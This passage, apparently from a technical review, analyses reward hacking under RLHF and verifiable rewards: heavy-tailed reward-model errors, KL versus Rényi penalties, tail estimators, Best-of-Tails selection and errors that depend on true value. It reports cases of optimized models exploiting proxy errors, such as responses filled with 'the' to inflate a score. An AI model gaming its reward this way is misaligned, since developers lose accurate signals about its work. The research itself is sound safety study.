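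These results fit the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty type. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a fixed weight of 1 generally penalizes the same change more heavily at higher orders. For small Gaussian shifts, the penalty at order 10 is ten times the KL penalty. Some of the added stability may therefore come from stronger regularization. A KL run with a larger weight would have tested this. The experiments also differ from the theorem's setting, because they subtracted a penalty with a fixed weight, while the theorem bounds the score for a given divergence budget.

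The gold score comes from a reward model that may share errors with the proxy, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between the proxy and human judgments would be.

The power transformation preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-N would pick the same answers for every κ. But it changes the scores' scale relative to the penalty, as well as their tail. With κ = 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, which makes a penalty of one unit per nat negligible by comparison. How much this affects training depends on the version of GRPO. The standard version divides by the spread of scores within each group of answers, so with four answers per prompt, as in these runs, even an extreme score is less than two standard deviations above the group's average.

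As a robustness check, Zhang and colleagues added mean-zero Weibull noise to the proxy score, with α between 0.2 and 0.5. The gold score again leveled off without collapsing. For this check they list only Rényi orders of 2 and above, so there is no KL run for comparison. The noise leaves the expected score of every answer unchanged, so a model cannot raise its expected score by favoring answers with large errors. The check therefore tests whether training tolerates noisy scores, not whether a penalty prevents a model from exploiting fixed errors.

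*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares penalties but does not make the tails heavier. In its experiments with human-feedback reward models, a KL penalty worked reasonably well, but a penalty on the gradient of the reward did better overall, especially with weaker reward models. The gradient penalty favors solutions where small parameter changes barely affect the score. However, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes, the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the model, not whether the outputs are correct.

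## Whether reward errors have such tails and whether the model fits

The effects in the last two sections occur only if reward errors have tails heavier than an exponential and the proxy score is close to the sum of a true value and independent errors. The first condition is hard to check, because computing an error requires both the proxy score and the true value of the same output. Most researchers have therefore measured only the tail of the score.

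### Measured scores

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models in 2024, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written, and both reward models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. (One passage names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer of the random sequences, but the plots name Starling.)

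The scores were examined in three ways. A normal probability plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a Gaussian, so a straight line means a good fit. An exponential probability plot does the same with an exponential distribution. On this plot, a Gaussian tail bends downward, while a stretched exponential curves upward more and more steeply. The third tool, the *Hill estimator*, measures the exponent of a power law and should settle at a constant value if the tail follows a power law.

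Pythia's scores for random tokens looked Gaussian. Starling's scores for Llama's texts did too, apart from a skew to the left; their exponential plot bent downward, and their Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, their exponential plot had an outlier, and their Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated at lower scores. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models appear light-tailed. They gave more weight to the results for Llama's texts because a language model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

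A Hill estimate that never settles is evidence against a power law but not against a stretched exponential, because it doesn't settle for that distribution either. The relevant evidence here is the exponential plot, which covers only scores common enough to occur in 16,000 draws.

To look further out in the tail, they ran ACG, a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best input it found scored 2.24 and had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under Llama. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.026. If scores were Gaussian, the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations. This search therefore found nothing like the enormous errors at low KL divergence that the theory describes, though a stronger search might.

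Scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, look similar. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used it to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. A truncated Gaussian fitted to the top 20% of the scores had an R² of 0.996 for one partial solution and 0.999 for the other, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. They checked nine further cases by eye, and these looked the same. R² is a lenient test, though, because sorted values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the quantiles of almost any smooth distribution.

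*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted 8,192 scores for each of four prompts and found that they need not be Gaussian. The scores came from the "gold" model, which stands in for the true value, so they cast doubt on the earlier assumption of a Gaussian V but provide little information about errors.

Even a score that looks Gaussian can contain stretched-exponential errors. If we drew 5,000 sums of 100 variables from the running example, we estimate that two or three would lie more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about one if the sums were exactly Gaussian. No one could distinguish the two distributions using a sample of this size.

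### From the tail of the score to the tail of the error

If V and X are independent, the tail of the score does limit the tail of the error. Let m be the median of V. The score exceeds x + m whenever X exceeds x and V is at least m, so

P(U > x + m) ≥ ½·P(X > x).

If the error X and the true value V are independent, a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error. Without independence, large errors can cancel against true values. Kwa and colleagues note that V and X could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed, but they consider this unusual. A heavy-tailed score doesn't show that the error is heavy-tailed, because the tail may come from V.

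Reward errors can be measured more directly on problems with checkable answers. If every answer is either right or wrong, the scores of the wrong answers show the distribution of their errors, up to a constant. Yano and colleagues collected such scores from six recent reward models, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but incorrect ones often had larger variance. The size of the error therefore depends on the true value, contrary to the independence assumption.

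For one of these settings, they also fitted the distributions that extreme value theory predicts for maxima, and the fit was reasonable. This doesn't determine α, because the largest value in a sample follows the same limiting distribution, the Gumbel, for Gaussian variables and for stretched exponentials with any α.

The tail also depends on which model writes the answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models with a measure called tail excess, which is negative when the very highest scores predict correctness poorly. On a programming benchmark, the tail excess for one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, was 0.130 with answers from Llama-3-8B but −0.127 with answers from Claude 3 Haiku. By N = 32, accuracy had fallen from its peak by about one percentage point with Llama-3-8B and 18 with Claude 3 Haiku. Testing a reward model with one generator may therefore poorly predict its behavior with another.

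### Why α is hard to estimate

Suppose we could observe M errors, and write X₍₁₎ ≥ X₍₂₎ ≥ … for their values in descending order. The Hill estimator is the average logarithmic distance of the k largest values from the next one:

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1, …, k.

For a power law with P(X > x) = x^{−b}, the Hill estimator H, computed from the k largest of M samples, tends to 1/b, with a standard error of about H/√k. For a stretched exponential with exponent α, H is roughly 1/(α·ln(M/k)), so it drifts towards zero as k/M shrinks.

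A small change turns this into an estimator of α. About i of the M values are as large as X₍ᵢ₎, so its surprisal is about ln(M/i). If the surprisal is q·x^α, then ln X increases by 1/α for each unit increase in the logarithm of the surprisal. This suggests

α̂ = Σ [ln ln(M/i) − ln ln(M/(k+1))] / Σ [ln X₍ᵢ₎ − ln X₍ₖ₊₁₎],

with both sums again over i = 1, …, k. The constant q cancels, and the relative standard error is about 1/√k.

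With M = 10,000 and k = 100, that is 10%, so for a true α of 0.5 most estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This uncertainty has a large effect when we extrapolate. The threshold that 1% of errors exceed has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. At a hundred times that threshold, the surprisal is 29 nats if α = 0.4 and 73 nats if α = 0.6.

Sampling error is not the main problem, though. The next table shows our own calculations of what the two estimators give, on average, for the top 1% of a large sample.

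| Distribution | Hill estimate | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exactly exp(−√x) | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same values plus 20 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| One summand of the running example | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x^{−3} | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Sum of 100 summands of the running example | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian with mean zero | 0.13 | 1.4 |

Both estimates use ratios of values, so adding a constant to every reward changes them. The constant doesn't affect how a reward model ranks answers, so the zero point is arbitrary, and we have to choose it before making either estimate.

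The running example and the power law are practically indistinguishable here and separate only further out. In the top 0.01%, the Hill estimate falls to 0.18 for the running example but stays at 0.33 for the power law. We would need a million errors to have a hundred values in that range.

A lognormal distribution can also look like a stretched exponential. If we match one to exp(−√x) at the top 1% and the top 0.01%, the tail probabilities in between differ by at most 16%. But at x = 2,500, the surprisal is 50 nats under the stretched exponential and only 28 under the lognormal.

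In the fifth row, which matters most for composite rewards, the sum of a hundred heavy-tailed errors gives an estimate above 1. An estimate that high would normally indicate a light tail, but it arises here because almost all deviations in ordinary samples come from many small errors adding up. A developer who adds up separate scores therefore learns more about the tail from the errors of each component than from the error of the total.

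Ten thousand draws reach a surprisal of about 9 nats, while the ACG search found an input at 1,340 nats. Training can also make a model frequently produce outputs that the base model almost never would. Any estimate of α from ordinary samples therefore assumes that the tail keeps its shape far beyond the range those samples cover.

### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nevertheless estimates a tail for every prompt and adapts the selection to it. It rescales the proxy score r to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the gap 1 − r is smaller than u with probability u^{1/κ}, where κ depends on the prompt.

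Hsu and colleagues' Weibull-type model describes how scores behave near an upper limit, so it is not a stretched exponential, which has no upper limit. They also use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many answers score near the maximum, rather than that a few lie far beyond all the others. In their heavy-tailed case, κ = 10, 79% of answers score above 0.9, compared with one in ten billion when κ = 0.1.

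The method draws N answers and applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), which has a power-law tail under the model. From the √N highest scores it obtains an estimate κ̂. It then picks one of the answers at random, with weights proportional to

[1 + (γ − 1)·r/τ]^{1/(γ−1)}, where γ = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀).

The constant κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts. If κ̂ is small, γ is close to 1 and the weights are nearly exp(r/τ), as under a KL penalty. If κ̂ is large, γ is close to 2 and the weights increase only linearly with the score, as under a chi-squared penalty. Hsu and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the loss in true reward. When many answers are near the maximum, the bound is lower for linear weights, because exponential ones amplify the proxy's errors more.

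The tests of Best-of-Tails used mathematics and science questions with checkable answers, three generating models, four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, and N up to 1,024. With best-of-N, accuracy typically rose and then fell as N increased. With linear weights, accuracy didn't fall, but it stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails typically reached a higher accuracy than linear weights and then held it. It beat every alternative on competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and a 2-billion-parameter reward model, but in some other combinations it only matched one of them. The pattern was the same on open-ended instructions, where another reward model scored the responses.

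The estimates behind these choices are rough. The estimator uses 32 scores at N = 1,024, which gives a relative standard error of about 18%, and seven at N = 50, which gives 38%. The gains suggest that adapting the selection to each prompt helps, but they are not evidence of heavy-tailed errors, because κ̂ describes only the proxy score.

Yano and colleagues try to separate the scores of correct and incorrect answers without labels. They fit two Gaussians to the scores for a prompt and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other Gaussian has the larger spread, they stop sampling at the N where the best incorrect answer should score as high as the best correct one. For RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which best-of-N often failed, this raised accuracy on the affected data and saved computation. The method depends on the two groups of scores being separate enough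 to recognize.

### Errors with a maximum size

Real scores have a maximum, so strictly they have no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over that range.

The maximum error can be very high. In one of their training runs, they added an artificial error that depended on how often the word "the" occurred. Although responses had at most 256 tokens, the proxy score rose above a billion, and the responses filled up with that word. The earlier calculations for capped errors apply to such cases.

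The objection holds when the maximum is low. If an automatic checker awards 0 or 1, its error can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the errors are independent, the sum of n of them has a tail that falls about as fast as a Gaussian one, and no single error can dominate the sum. Optimization can still favor wrong answers that the checker accepts, but not through the single jump studied here.

### Errors that depend on the true value

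Independence is harder to defend. In the earlier counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, only outputs with V between −1 and 1 have errors, so optimization cannot push average V above 1. If all outputs had independent errors of the same variance, 4, the average V of outputs scoring above a threshold t would grow like t/5. Making the score exact for the best outputs therefore makes selection much less useful. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit in the counterexample as 0. By our calculation it is 1, since a higher V within this range still reduces the error needed to reach the threshold.)

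Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two kinds of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly Gaussian with covariance c. For large t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

If V has a larger variance than X, the true value grows without limit for every possible c. It can fall when X has the larger variance. For example, with Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −t/4. But score and true value are then also negatively correlated among ordinary outputs, so a developer could notice the problem before optimizing.

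Their second case has no such warning built in. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the probability of an error above x, given V, is

exp(−V·((x/η)^p − 1)) for x > η.

Over all outputs, the errors have the power-law tail (η/x)^p, and the largest ones occur almost only where V is small. As the threshold t rises, the average V falls like (η/t)^p toward zero, its lowest possible value. With independent errors, it would return to 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that the average falls faster when the tail is lighter, because p is then larger.

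Heavier tails are not necessarily safer. In their example, the average V among outputs with an error above x is exactly P(X > x). The same construction works for stretched exponentials if we replace (x/η)^p with exp(q·x^α). Best-of-N selects errors that occur about once in N draws, so with N candidates, average V falls to roughly 1/N for either tail shape.

Dependence may also explain why optimization can reduce true value even though measured scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest this explanation for experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw true value fall under strong optimization. Outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. Gui and colleagues found that the wrong answers at the top of the programming benchmark looked polished rather than malformed. This also suggests that large errors belong to particular kinds of answers and are not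 random noise.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot rule out the worst outcomes without a mathematical description of the gap between goal and proxy. They consider such outcomes the plausible default under strong optimization. The first claim agrees with Gui and colleagues' proof that measurements at moderate N cannot exclude a later fall. The second claim needs evidence about how real errors depend on true value. The examples above range from unlimited growth to complete collapse but don't show which is typical.

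### Scores that are not sums of independent parts

A single reward model outputs one number, and its error has no natural division into n independent parts. We can always define the error as U − V, but U and V must then share a scale. As with the power transformation described earlier, a developer could stretch the scale, which would change α but not which answers best-of-N selects. The tail exponent of an error is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the true value.

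The model fits better when developers add up separate scores, such as points for the items on a checklist or rewards for the steps of a long task. If the total is instead the lowest of the component scores, an output needs a large error in every component to get a large error in the total. With five independent errors from the running example, raising all of them to 400 takes about 100 nats, compared with 20 for raising one. If errors multiply, their logarithms add, and a product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal. The product can then have a heavy tail even when no single factor does.

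Separate scores are rarely independent either. One model may grade all the items, and the same misleading feature can raise every grade. A hundred components may then behave like a few independent ones, so best-of-N would reach the transition with fewer candidates. With ten components, it did so at about 5,000.
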